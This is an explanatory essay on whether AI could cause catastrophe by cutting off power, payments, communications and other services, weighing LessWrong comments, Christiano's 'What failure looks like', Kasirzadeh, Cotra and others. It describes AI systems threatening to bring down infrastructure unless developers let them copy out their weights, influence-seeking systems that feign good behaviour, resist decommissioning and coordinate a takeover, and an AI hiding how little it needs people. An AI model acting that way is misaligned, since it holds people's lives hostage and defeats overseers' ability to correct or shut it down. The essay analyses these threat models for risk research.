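# AI catastrophe through the loss of power, finance, communications and information

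## The claim that losing everyday services could be catastrophe enough

An artificial intelligence (AI) system could in principle ruin a society just by leaving people without the services they depend on, such as electricity, water, health care, payments and communications. These services all run on systems that can fail or that somebody can switch off. Much of the writing about AI catastrophe focuses on engineered pandemics and machines that seize power by force. The claim about everyday services is less dramatic, and it appeals to people who find those scenarios hard to believe.

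One person who has made this claim is Nigel Burton-White, an automotive engineer and self-described AI layman who divides his time between China and Denmark. He made it in a comment on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-running debate about AI risk. He was commenting on Roko's *Stuxnet, not Skynet* (2023), a post about how an AI could defeat humanity with ordinary weapons. (Stuxnet was a computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, and Skynet is the machine enemy in the *Terminator* films.) The post is dated 4 November 2023 in the site's index (LessWrong, 2023), and Burton-White commented between then and May 2024.

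Burton-White writes that a "non-aligned AGI" would only need to "reduce and then remove our access to information and communication". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can match people across most kinds of mental work. Health care, energy and water supplies, finance, contact across borders, access to knowledge and control of manufacturing would then stop working in the ways the present population needs. His evidence comes from where he lives. Almost everything there runs through the internet, and he thinks a few weeks without it would do significant harm. If the loss were permanent, he imagines, people would forage and no longer live in large societies. He writes, "AGI wins and not a single paper clip in sight." The paper clip refers to a well-known thought experiment, which he found otherworldly, in which an AI with the sole goal of making paper clips turns the whole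 world into them.

A second lay reader under Roko's post described a similar catastrophe involving food and freight, and explained how the dependence might arise. Regions that automate their farms, factories and logistics outcompete those that do not, so nearly everyone eventually automates. AI systems then sabotage food production and industrial logistics, and people starve, freeze or go without medicine. Governments collapse and wars follow, which keeps people from organising any resistance. This reader thought that pointing to the general weaknesses of industrial society would persuade more sceptics than talk of nanobots. Matthew Butterick, in *Domination*, similarly asks why an AI would manufacture humanoid soldiers, like the killer robots in films, when simpler and cheaper methods exist. That seems right as far as it goes, but a method's simplicity and low cost are only some reason to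 think an AI might choose it, and very little reason to think it would cause a catastrophe.

### Misalignment, critical infrastructure and dependence

A misaligned AI system pursues goals its makers and users did not intend, but it need not be malicious. For example, a water company might tell a control system to keep the number of reported faults down, and the system might learn to suppress the reports while pipes continue to burst. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that far larger harms also require neither consciousness nor hostility in the machine. They distinguish misalignment from harmful use by people, failures inside organisations and reckless competition between developers. Any of these could also cause a blackout, and the effects would look much the same, so evidence that power grids are fragile is not by itself evidence about misaligned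 AI.

Critical infrastructure means the systems a society cannot do without for long, such as power, water, health care, payments and communications. How long people can manage without them varies a great deal. A patient on a ventilator needs electricity constantly, while a household with some food and cash can wait days for the card network to come back.

A society depends on a system when it can no longer perform a function without it, or can do so only with great difficulty. Heavy use alone does not amount to dependence. For example, a shop that takes nine in ten payments by card does not depend on the card network until it gets rid of its till and float of coins, because until then it can still take cash.

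What people depend on also matters. Burton-White describes dependence on the internet, which already exists. Dependence on AI would arise if grid operators, banks or hospitals handed tasks to AI systems and then lost the staff who could do the work by hand. A blackout does harm because people depend on electricity. A misaligned system would be well placed to cause one if the grid depended on that system, though it might also break in from outside. Another reader in the thread under Roko's post adds that dependence makes a system hard to unplug, because people keep benefiting from it even while it does harm. No one would need to force the handover, either. In another comment, Burton-White hopes that an AGI will replace what he calls outdated and corrupt political classes.

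### The comment as an argument

Set out in order, the comment has three premises and a conclusion. A different part of the assessment bears on each premise.

1. **Dependence is deep.** Without information and communication, health care, energy, water, finance and manufacturing cannot serve the present population. One tests this by tracing how a failure spreads from one service to the next, and by estimating the deaths and losses that follow.
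2. **A misaligned AI system can take the access away.** The test is to check how such a system could start the loss: what it would have to control, and what would lead it to act.
3. **The loss lasts.** Here the test is whether a society could recover, with manual operation, cash, spare parts and outside help.

Conclusion: large societies cease to function.

In the first premise, Burton-White moves from information and communication to water, a step that is easy to miss. A pump does not need the internet in the way a video call does. Whether it stops depends on how the utility controls it, whether staff can run it by hand, and whether they can still get power and chemicals when nobody can place an order. The answer will differ between utilities, and probably between countries.

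Burton-White has some direct experience relevant to the second premise, since he writes from behind China's national firewall, which blocks many of the sites he would like to use. The firewall shows that whoever controls a network can withhold parts of it from a whole country. But he has also written that ordinary life in China, by which he means food, family, exercise and health care, is very easy. If anything, his case counts against the idea that a society begins to fail once somebody restricts its information. However, the Chinese state has every reason to keep shops and hospitals running, while a misaligned AI system might have none.

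One reader under Roko's post pointed out, though, that an AI in a data centre needs electricity, cooling, communications companies and technicians. A system that planned ahead would have reason to keep at least part of the grid running until robots could do that work. But an AI could still cut off services by mistake, even if it gained nothing from their loss. The reader who wrote about food and freight thought that people give too little attention to this kind of miscalculation.

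The third premise has the least support. The claim that a few weeks offline would do significant harm is modest and plausible. But Burton-White asks his readers to imagine a permanent loss, and he gives no reason why engineers would fail to restore the connection or why people would fail to build a cruder one. In one reply in the thread, the loss of services is only a stage, after which the AI does something worse. Burton-White also generalizes from the place where he lives to humanity as a whole. Sienicki and Sienicki object to this kind of generalization in arguments about extinction because populations are spread out, their circumstances differ, and some of them may adapt even after severe disruption.

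### Four sizes of catastrophe

How alarming the conclusion is depends on what one means by catastrophe, and people who discuss AI risk do not all mean the same thing. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, from September 2026, includes a cyberattack that cripples infrastructure among the feared routes to disaster, and collects estimates of "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Elon Musk has said around 20%, Geoffrey Hinton 10% to 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei 10% to 25% for a "catastrophic outcome". Yet as Axios notes, some people mean literal extinction by doom, and others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Two people who both answer 20% may be predicting different events. (Hinton calls such numbers wild guesses in any case.)

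Catastrophes can be sorted into four levels of severity. The lowest is the local disaster, which has no agreed numerical threshold. The second is a legal threshold set by California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, enacted on 29 September 2025. The act took effect on 1 January 2026, according to a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has the full text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The third level is global catastrophe, and its figure comes from Bostrom and Ćirković's edited book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Baum (2009) reviewed for the journal *Risk Analysis*. The highest is existential catastrophe, for which Sienicki and Sienicki give three endpoints.

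| Level | Threshold | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Local disaster | No agreed number | One town or region suffers, and outside help can meet the need |
| Catastrophic risk under SB 53 | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property damage and losses above $1 billion | The harm arises from a single incident in which a frontier AI model does one of three listed things |
| Global catastrophe (Bostrom and Ćirković) | Roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage | Humanity can still recover; otherwise the event belongs one row down |
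| Existential catastrophe (Sienicki and Sienicki) | No number | Extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, or permanent loss of human influence over the future |

The money threshold rises by a factor of 10,000 between the middle rows, and the casualty threshold by a factor of 200,000. The casualty gap is even larger than that factor suggests, because California counts serious injuries as well as deaths. California's threshold is low because it is meant to define the risks that large developers must assess and write about publicly, rather than the end of civilisation. When such a risk turns into actual harm, the developer must report the incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

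The wording of SB 53 also fits service loss rather badly. The law lists three categories: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; conduct without meaningful human oversight that is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; and escape from the control of the developer or user. A "frontier model" is one whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. If a hospital network's AI system, working within its permissions, mishandled drug orders and sixty patients died, the deaths would exceed the law's casualty threshold. But the event would not clearly fit any of the three categories, and the system might not be a frontier model. The "single incident" requirement also excludes what the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken a society.

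It is also unclear which losses count. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier draft set the threshold at more than 100 people and referred to damage to "rights in money or property". The enacted text lowers the threshold to 50 people and refers only to "property", tangible or intangible. If a model wipes out a bank balance, that is presumably a loss of intangible property. Meals that a restaurant could not sell during an outage are a less clear case, and a court might well exclude them.

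For the most severe catastrophes, permanence matters more than size. Burton-White's scenario leaves foragers alive, so it is not extinction, but it would be irreversible collapse if nobody could ever rebuild. Sienicki and Sienicki add that recovery need not bring back today's institutions or technologies, only enough capacity for a viable human future. If a society collapsed and built something quite different two generations later, that would be horrific, but not an existential catastrophe in their sense. They also state that severe disruption by AI is a weaker claim than any permanent outcome, and needs less evidence.

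### A week without card payments

If card payments stopped working for a week in one town, it would be a local disaster at most, even if the local paper called it a catastrophe. Shops would take cash and regulars would run up a tab, though a few people would be unable to pay for a prescription.

Suppose card payments fail for a week across a country where people normally spend $5 billion a day by card (the figures are invented). The outage would interrupt $35 billion of spending, but most of that would still happen because people would find cash or buy later. If a tenth of it never did, the loss would be $3.5 billion, more than three times the dollar threshold for catastrophic AI risk in California's SB 53. The outage would still fall outside the law unless a frontier model had caused it in one of the listed ways and the lost sales qualified as property.

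At the same $3.5 billion a week, the outage would have to last nearly 2,900 weeks to reach Bostrom and Ćirković's $10 trillion. It isn't an existential catastrophe either, because the cards work again on the eighth day.

The same event can therefore be a catastrophe in a newspaper, be large enough to count as one in California but perhaps not meet the legal definition, and not be a catastrophe at all to somebody who studies global risk. Readers can be misled when a writer switches between these senses without saying so. For example, a writer shows that losing card payments would be catastrophic, meaning that it would cause several billion dollars in losses, and a reader who associates AI catastrophe with the end of civilisation takes this as evidence that civilisation could end. The outage would have to last for months in many countries at once, and stop wages, wholesale food orders and pharmacy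 supplies as well as shopping, before 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses became plausible. For civilisation to end, the survivors would have to permanently lose the capacity to rebuild a working society, even one without card payments.

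## Versions in which services stop suddenly

Services could stop suddenly if a misaligned AI system cut them off on purpose, which is roughly what Burton-White has in mind, or if many automated systems failed together and nobody could restore service. A joint failure can begin without anyone gaining from it, but a deliberate cut-off requires a system that stands to gain, and such a system is hard to find while AI runs on electricity that people supply.

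### Deliberate withdrawal

*Safety Cases* (2024), a report on how developers could justify the safety of advanced AI, describes how AI systems could deliberately cut off services. In its scenario, AI systems have become so integral to hospitals, electric grids and food supply chains that shutting them down would do great damage. The systems could then "go on strike", privately threatening to bring down infrastructure unless their developers helped them copy out their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A system whose weights were on somebody else's computers could keep running after its developers tried to switch it off. The developers would risk a catastrophe whether they refused or gave in.

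This version requires intent only in the sense that the AI system must choose the outage because the outage serves its goal. The system could stop services within minutes because it already runs the equipment, but gaining that control would probably take years.

How a sudden outage ends depends on why the AI system caused it. A system that cuts services to bargain has a reason to restore them once it gets what it asked for, and it does best if the threat alone is enough. A system that cuts services to weaken people has no such reason, but weakening people only helps it as a first step towards something else, such as seizing data centres or stopping anyone from building a rival. Neither purpose leads directly to people living as foragers.

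A strike by one hospital's scheduling system would not cause a catastrophe. The staff would go back to paper, the vendor would withdraw the product, and other hospitals would check their own copies. *Safety Cases* lists the strike among the strategies that need many AI systems to take part, because developers can tighten their controls after a single system misbehaves.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) suggests that many misaligned systems might come to hold such positions by deceiving people into thinking that wide deployment is safe, and then exploit them. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), suggests that especially savvy agents would work their way into power grids and financial systems, which would make them harder to deactivate. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022)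 notes that a misaligned system could control an automated grid or factory much more easily than one that needs human labour. Strikes by AI systems therefore become easier as human staff leave. Still, as Sienicki and Sienicki note, people who delegate work may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing whoever does the work, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. For example, a utility that could switch to another supplier's software over a weekend would have little to fear from a strike.

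### What the AI itself depends on

The main objection is that a strike could also destroy the AI that launched it. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, raises this objection in *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI means transformative AI). The post responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known pessimist about AI, who wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as if "everybody on the face of the Earth suddenly falls over dead". AI Impacts replies that an AI could make humans lose without winning, because both sides can lose.

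An AI that killed the people who maintain and supply its infrastructure would destroy what keeps it running, which includes much more than the electricity and technicians that one reader mentioned under Roko's post. People also make replacements for the countless parts of the grid that can break. The GPUs that AI runs on last about five to seven years, and making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, spread around the world with only a few key firms at each step. Much of the knowledge is in engineers' heads and is passed on through apprenticeship, and other organisations have found it difficult to copy.

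AI Impacts considers several ways the AI might get around this problem. It might work out how to do all these jobs itself, but until it had tried them it would be risking its survival on untested skills. Even robots with hands as good as ours would still have to learn the trades. It could practise first, but people would find it much easier to spot an AI making semiconductors or maintaining its own grid than one lying about its goals. It could enslave or persuade the engineers, but it would need all the relevant ones, across many countries. Or it might not care whether it survived, but then it may well have no long-term goals, and so less reason to seize power. AI Impacts concedes that some humans commit murder-suicide and that a machine might do something similar.

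This objection concerns killing everyone, and its strength against service loss depends on which services stop. It is probably stronger against a general blackout, because a data centre needs power constantly and most people can manage without it for days. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* makes the same point about the grid. The objection is weak against a selective cut-off, because an AI system could stop card payments without touching the power stations, and the crews would keep working, at least until they noticed their wages had stopped.

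Because processors last for some time, the AI could also act before it had a chip factory, as long as it had good reason to expect one before its existing processors wore out. A commenter on the AI Impacts post makes a related complaint that the post never approaches the problem as an AI trying to solve it would, and so overlooks obvious partial remedies. The commenter agrees that a power-seeking AI would need a habitable Earth for more than zero days, and finds it an interesting question how many more.

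### A patient system would wait

An AI that planned ahead could avoid most of this trouble by waiting until people had automated the mines, power plants and chip factories it needed. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026), who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, defines the end of that wait as the point when a population of AI systems, together with the chips, factories and robots that support them, could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. In the full post, published in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she argues that AIs would have to be self-sufficient before they wiped out everyone, but that they might take control of the world earlier, while people still did key physical tasks for them.

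Forecasts of when AI will no longer need humans differ widely. In the 2026 conversation *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, puts the chance within twenty years below 10%. His median is 50 years, and he gives a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

Lee's doubts come from writing about robots. Six years earlier he had seen delivery robots work well on pavements, but they still aren't everywhere. He expects machines to do 95% to 99% of many jobs, with people doing the rest in person at sites all over the world, such as a mine in Chile. He also thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that today's robots are probably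 limited more by their intelligence than by their bodies, and that companies will train AI on specialist factory work because automating it is profitable.

Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AIs takes tens of millions of people, and she would like someone to track the number. If only thousands were needed, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could keep the AIs running while everyone else went without services. Lee accepts that an AI could in theory run a society by directing willing people through earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace them. But he thinks this would also take tens of millions of people.

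Waiting until AI no longer needs people therefore delays the threat of a total cut-off, perhaps by decades if Lee is right, but also makes it worse. By then, people will probably have given up many of the jobs and skills that would let them do without AI. The warning signs would also be less useful. AI Impacts expects people to notice an AI practising chip-making, but Cotra expects AI companies and chip makers to race to automate their own work as soon as they can, so the practice would happen openly as ordinary business.

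A later post in Planned Obsolescence separates AI research from AI production, which covers chips, chip factories, power plants and everything else that AI systems run on. For each field, Cotra asks when machines could first produce anything at all without people, however slowly. Farming has not reached that point, because tractors would sit idle without farmers. She expects AI research to reach it within a couple of years and production to follow later. Between those two points, AI systems might be very good at improving AI but still rely on people to maintain the power plants. A system able to plan a total cut-off would not then survive it, so it would be limited to threats and selective cuts.

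Waiting would also be risky for the AI, because its makers might retrain or replace it, or a rival system might overtake it. An impatient or badly informed system might therefore act too early, and a failed attempt could still do great harm.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) uses a bargaining model to show how human leverage fades. People and an AI divide one unit of resources, with people getting a share *x*. If *x* is at least *m*, the amount needed to sustain human labour, institutions and infrastructure, the AI works at full productivity. Below *m*, it works at a fraction *θ* of full productivity, so a higher *θ* means a more independent AI.

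Take an AI that gives no weight to human welfare. If it cooperates, it gets 1 − *x* of its maximum output. If it keeps everything and does without people, it gets *θ*. It gains from cooperation only when *x* is less than 1 − *θ*. People, for their part, are better off than before AI only when *x* is greater than some share *h*. An arrangement that benefits both sides can exist only if

*θ* < 1 − max(*m*, *h*).

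Suppose, using invented figures, that AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands, so people need a quarter of them to match their old standard of living. Suppose also that a fifth is enough to sustain their institutions. Then *h* is 0.25, *m* is 0.2, and no such arrangement is possible once *θ* reaches 0.75, so people lose their leverage well before the AI is fully independent. The condition does not depend on the AI's capability, so in this model even a highly capable system that still needs repair crews has to keep them supplied.

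Mohseni also points out that people can have less if bargaining breaks down than they had before AI. A strike would exploit that difference. A country that had kept its manual control rooms could go back to something like its old life, while one that had closed them would be worse off than if it had never automated. Mohseni also draws on the theory of conflict, in which a side whose power is growing cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms, so the declining side may prefer to act while it still can. People who saw that they were losing leverage would therefore have a reason to restrict AI early, and a misaligned system would have a reason to hide how little it needed them.

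### Christiano's correlated automation failure

Other accounts of a sudden stop do not depend on one AI system with a plan. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has run OpenAI's language model alignment team, wrote *What failure looks like* (2019) to give what he considered a more realistic picture than the usual one, in which a powerful, malicious AI takes its creators by surprise. Part I describes a slow loss of control, and part II describes a faster collapse that he calls "going out with a bang".

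Part II begins in training, when developers try out a vast number of possible behaviours and keep the ones that score well. Some of these behaviours may be ways of seeking influence, and they will score well too, because a high score is a good way to gain influence. Christiano does not know how often this would happen, but he worries because many different goals would lead a system to seek influence. However, training gradually changes behaviour that already works, so it might get a system's goals roughly right before the system was sophisticated enough to fake having them.

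Once people deploy them, influence-seeking systems make themselves useful by earning money for their owners and giving reasonable policy advice, and they look innocuous. Occasionally one fails badly. An automated company might disappear with the money, or a law enforcement system might start seizing resources and resist when people try to decommission it. People fix these failures, but if they fix the small ones quickly, they may never see a medium-sized failure that would warn them of a larger one.

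In a 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's AI safety podcast, AXRP, Christiano explained why fixing small failures might leave the large one in place. He compared the AI to an employee who cares only about performance reviews. If the employee fools the manager this week, the manager can start judging the work over a month instead. This handles every problem anyone has seen so far, but the employee might still cheat if the cheating were so thorough that it could never lead to a bad review.

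In Christiano's scenario, people hand over more and more work to automated systems until they could not recover from a correlated automation failure, in which many systems fail together because they share a cause or disturb one another. Christiano expects the failure to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, because a society under strain reaches the point of no recovery sooner and the shock itself can trigger the failure. A few systems go wrong and change the conditions in which others work. Those systems then begin to fail too, because the new conditions are too different from their training, and people panic and make mistakes of their own.

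An influence-seeking system that had behaved well for years could stop at this point because good behaviour was only a means of gaining influence. While people can restore order, a system that grabs power will probably lose what it has, so it does better by staying useful. Once people can no longer do so, it has little to gain from pleasing them, and its influence depends on how much it controls after the catastrophe.

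An AI system's decision to turn against people also depends on what it expects other AI systems to do, as Christiano explained in a 2023 talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*. He compares the situation to a revolt or a coup. Each system has good reason to behave if it expects the others to side with people, but loses that reason if it expects them to join in. A war could cause this change in expectations, because it makes strange behaviour harder to notice and stop. Each system that turns then makes the next more likely to do so.

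The first failures in this version can happen without intent, because a system can simply break under unfamiliar conditions, but making the collapse permanent requires intent or something that works like it. Christiano says that the immediate damage might be hard to tell from an ordinary breakdown or conflict, and that the key difference is that influence-seeking systems remain afterwards and are too sophisticated for people to get rid of. Without them, a society might still rebuild. The build-up takes years and the collapse is rapid, though he does not say whether "rapid" means hours or months.

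A listener at the February 2023 talk asked whether the world was already in this position, since a large fraction of humanity would die if the power grid went out. Christiano thought that was plausible, but his claim was about AI systems of a particular kind failing together, not about every electronic device. He said that if every deep learning system then in use had turned against people at once, people would probably have been OK. Whether that is still true depends on how much work they have handed over to AI since then.

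The obvious remedy is to depend less on AI. Christiano doubts that unaided humans could withstand a correlated failure without a large, deliberate effort to reduce that dependence, which he says "might itself be very expensive". In the interview with Filan, he explains that if AI is by far the most efficient way to get things done, nobody has a comparable alternative to hand the work back to. He adds that a company that holds back gives up a good deal of value, and can always argue that a less careful competitor will go ahead anyway. A bank that kept enough trained clerks to run its payments by hand would have to pay them every year to prepare for a failure that had never happened.

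### Robot armies and mutual policing

In a comment under Christiano's post, Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long written about AI risk, objected that the wording of part II misled readers into thinking that the scenario involved no robot armies. He cited a Vox article as an example. In his view, the misaligned systems end up controlling or creating military power, and then take everything from people, who could not fight back even if they were united.

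Christiano partly agreed. He accepted that robot armies are an important aspect of part II, and that "lots of obvious destruction" had been an understatement. But he thought the failure would come before any robot army could defeat a united humanity, because there are easier ways to fail than losing a clean war. He stood by his example of military leaders who give an order and find that nothing happens. When Shulman pressed him on timing, Christiano said a robot takeover would follow shortly after things went badly wrong, perhaps about a year later.

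This exchange limits part II's usefulness as an example of a catastrophe without spectacular weapons. Shulman reads the loss of services as a stage on the way to a takeover by force, and the force might cause much of the harm. The researcher Vanessa Kosoy questioned whether an AI would need an army, since it might take over mainly by persuasion and manipulation, but even then the loss would be permanent because of the takeover.

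The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a different problem, which is that the systems with the most influence also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they should want to police one another and make catastrophes less likely. He compared the scenario to every world leader launching a coup at the same moment. The world might not recover from that, but it is unlikely because the leaders have no strong way to coordinate.

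Wei Dai, another commenter, replied that a catastrophe might be a faster or surer route to influence than following the rules. The systems might expect people to organise and take influence back from them, or they might expect to seize human property in the confusion. People might even give them more power to deal with the crisis. Dai also pointed to China's warlord era, when many military commanders broke away without especially strong agreement among themselves. Ngo answered that the outcome would depend on how well the systems that stood to benefit could coordinate against the opposition of the others. He thought this would be difficult if each system had about as much power as a company has now, and fairly easy if each had as much as a country.

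I find Ngo's objection fairly convincing for a world with many different AI systems, each with modest power. Christiano's comparison with a coup partly answers it, since mutual policing works only while each system expects the others to keep it up. But his answer requires many systems to share the same hidden disposition and recognise when to act. Some would probably act too soon, which would give people a warning. Christiano expects crazy behaviour from AI systems on a smaller scale first, but he fears that developers would respond by training the systems not to try anything small. He put the plausibility of his conclusions at "tens of percent", and in the 2019 thread he said that people avoid catastrophe in his median outcome.

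Ngo later reread the post and became more sceptical of part II, which he found too vague about what the failing systems would do. It did not specify how well the systems would have to cooperate to stop people from dealing with them one at a time. Nor did it specify whether they would need to control armies, or only basic infrastructure, before a society could no longer recover.

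## Versions in which damage builds up slowly

In Christiano's account, a shock starts the collapse, but the loss lasts because people have already handed over too much to recover. Other writers focus more on this earlier handover, and some of them leave out the shock.

### Weak societies and small shocks

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, argue that people who study threats to human survival concentrate too much on whatever strikes a society, such as an asteroid or a superintelligent machine, and too little on the state the society is in at the time. They write the risk as a product:

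*existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure*

A hazard is an outside source of danger. Vulnerability is a weakness in a society's own political, economic, legal or social systems. Exposure is the number and kind of points where the hazard can reach those systems. For example, an earthquake is a risk only where buildings or institutions are in an earthquake zone and could fail in a quake of that size.

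Because the terms multiply, a hazard a tenth as large does just as much harm to a society that is ten times as vulnerable. Liu and colleagues conclude that a spectacular hazard is enough to end a civilisation but isn't necessary. The collapse still needs a trigger, but it could be one minor event or many that nobody notices. They base this on historical studies in which small shocks brought down societies that were already weak. However, the formula is more useful for sorting risks than for estimating them, because it has no units and so can't be used to calculate how weak a modern society would have to be for a small shock to bring it down.

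They sort vulnerabilities by how people come to have them. Some are part of being human, such as the constant need for food and water. Others come from omission, for example when nobody sets up an organisation to manage a global crisis. Others come from negligence, and their example is a centralised electricity grid built to a uniform design. A vulnerability can also be intentional, as when an intelligence service finds a flaw in infrastructure software and keeps it secret to use later. A misaligned AI system might find the same flaw.

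Liu and colleagues count the internet and the energy markets as exposures, because one failure in a shared system can reach many societies. In their terms, Burton-White's worry about a few weeks offline is largely about exposure. People often accept exposure knowingly. The US government spent billions rebuilding New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina, aware that the city would still be unsafe, because people had other reasons to live there. A hospital makes a similar choice, and on most days the right one, when it gives up paper records.

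### Kasirzadeh's two hypotheses

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes a decisive hypothesis from an accumulative one. Under the decisive hypothesis, the danger is an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The standard example is an AI that turns the world into paper clips. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken a society's resilience until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Kasirzadeh compares these disruptions to greenhouse gas emissions, which seem minor individually but accumulate.

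The smaller disruptions are mostly what people already call the social or ethical risks of AI, such as disinformation, surveillance and job losses. Researchers have tended to treat these risks as a separate subject from extinction. If the accumulative hypothesis is right, that separation is a mistake, because the social risks are an early part of a process that can end in extinction.

Kasirzadeh borrows four stages from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another.

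1. **Perturbation.** Something goes wrong in one place, such as a software bug in one AI model.
2. **Propagation.** The disturbance spreads along connections, as the failure of one power station can spread through a grid.
3. **Amplification.** The disturbance grows, either because other systems build on a wrong result or because it travels round a loop and comes back larger.
4. **Transition.** Past some threshold, a small further change moves the whole system into a different state, as a glass under rising pressure suddenly shatters.

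Suppose an AI system underestimates how much insulin a region needs. Wholesalers' ordering systems use the forecast and buy too little. Patients see half-empty shelves and stock up, which makes the shortage worse. If the manufacturer then commits the region's supply to another buyer under a long contract, the shortage continues even after the bug is fixed. A pharmacist could stop this with a phone call at almost any point before the contract, and in a healthy society somebody usually does. The accumulative hypothesis concerns what happens as fewer people are able to step in like this.

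A superintelligence could pass through the same stages very quickly. It alone would disturb nearly every part of society, and nothing would effectively counter it. In the accumulative case, many AI systems each disturb a few institutions, and the danger comes from the overlap between these disturbances.

### The perfect storm of 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. Fake videos and targeted propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible, and governments of all kinds watch their citizens closely. Homes are full of connected devices that criminals can exploit, including mirrors and refrigerators.

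In Kasirzadeh's scenario, an AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents at once, and billions of people lose electricity. Financial markets, which AI had already made unstable, collapse. People riot, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks begin to fail as conditions change. Each government is too busy with its own crisis to help organise a global response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Kasirzadeh concludes that recovery would be extremely difficult and that the collapse could be irreversible.

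The cyberattack weakens this story as an illustration of slow damage. According to the hypothesis, a "modest perturbation" should be enough once a society is sufficiently fragile, but a simultaneous attack on three continents would be an emergency even in a rich and trusting society. The story therefore doesn't show how much of the harm comes from the years of decline and how much from the attack. A better illustration would follow the same decline with a bad winter storm or a faulty software update. The story also includes laboratories that use AI to make deadlier pathogens, and it ends in war, so a large share of the deaths could come from direct attacks on people.

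These versions hardly need a misaligned AI system, because criminals, propagandists, governments and employers do most of the damage by using AI for their own ends.

The story does explain quite well why an outage might last longer than the damage to the equipment would suggest. If people no longer believe official messages, some will ignore a notice to boil their water, and some will refuse to let a repair crew onto their street. Such distrust could plausibly add weeks to a blackout, though it doesn't cause one.

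### Whether the collapse would last, and whether anyone could see it coming

Kasirzadeh responds to the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without anything like extinction or permanent ruin. She argues that past civilisations were far less connected, and points to COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies, supply chains and daily life around the world.

This reply shows that damage can spread to everyone, but not that it would be permanent. COVID-19 is good evidence that a crisis can reach everyone, but it did not cause an irreversible collapse. Liu and colleagues offer better support when they note that once-separate civilisations have merged into one. If a crisis affects everyone, no unaffected neighbour can send engineers and transformers. But that is a reason to expect a slower recovery, rather than no recovery.

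The other objection is that the model is too complex to use, because nobody could track the combined effect of so many small disruptions. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is an advantage, because it makes the model more realistic than the paper-clip story and suggests monitoring for critical thresholds and early warning signs. This answers only half of the objection, since a realistic model may still be useless in practice. She leaves setting the thresholds to other work and accepts that finding the warning signs is an open problem.

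In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh gives a more practical answer, using financial crises as her model. Over decades of deregulation, banks kept less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so its difficulty never led to stricter rules, and the whole system became fragile without anyone correcting it. Central banks now use stress tests to estimate whether a bank could still meet its obligations after a sudden shock, so resilience can be measured in at least one complicated system. Balance sheets make this easier for banks. Nobody has a comparable figure for public trust, or for how many of a water company's staff could still run it by hand, although those staff could at least be counted.

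Vredenburgh also explains why people might see this kind of risk and still not act. Each new AI system adds very little risk and brings a real benefit, so a cautious hospital could reasonably buy one. The reason for caution becomes clear only when someone considers all the purchases together, and usually nobody is responsible for doing that.

### Bales's polycrisis

The philosopher Adam Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, breaks a similar scenario into separate claims. A polycrisis is a set of crises that make one another worse. Bales makes three assumptions about the coming decades. The first is that power stays spread among many people, companies and governments. The second is that AI speeds up social change, but AI tools and more agile institutions help people keep up. The third is that AI agents become common, but none is so insatiable that it would conquer the world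 to achieve its goal.

These assumptions rule out the usual story of a sudden takeover, at least at the start. Bales does not argue for them, and allows the harms to make them false later.

The first claim, HARMS, is that AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm. The candidates include cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, new access to weapons, accidents, unemployment, and the concentration of wealth and power. In the paper, finished in February 2025, Bales called the cyber abilities of language models rudimentary, which is no longer true of the best ones. Bales illustrates the costs with the WannaCry attack on Britain's National Health Service, which cost £92 million.

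Accidents matter most for everyday services. AI could make fewer mistakes than the people it replaces and still do more harm, because one mistake can bring down an entire highly connected system. If an AI controller made a tenth as many errors as human staff but each error cut off twenty times as many homes, total harm would double.

INTERACTION is the claim that the harms together are much worse than the sum of the harms taken separately. If *h*<sub>1</sub> to *h*<sub>*n*</sub> are the separate harms and *H* is the harm when they all occur together, then

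*H* ≫ *h*<sub>1</sub> + *h*<sub>2</sub> + … + *h*<sub>*n*</sub>.

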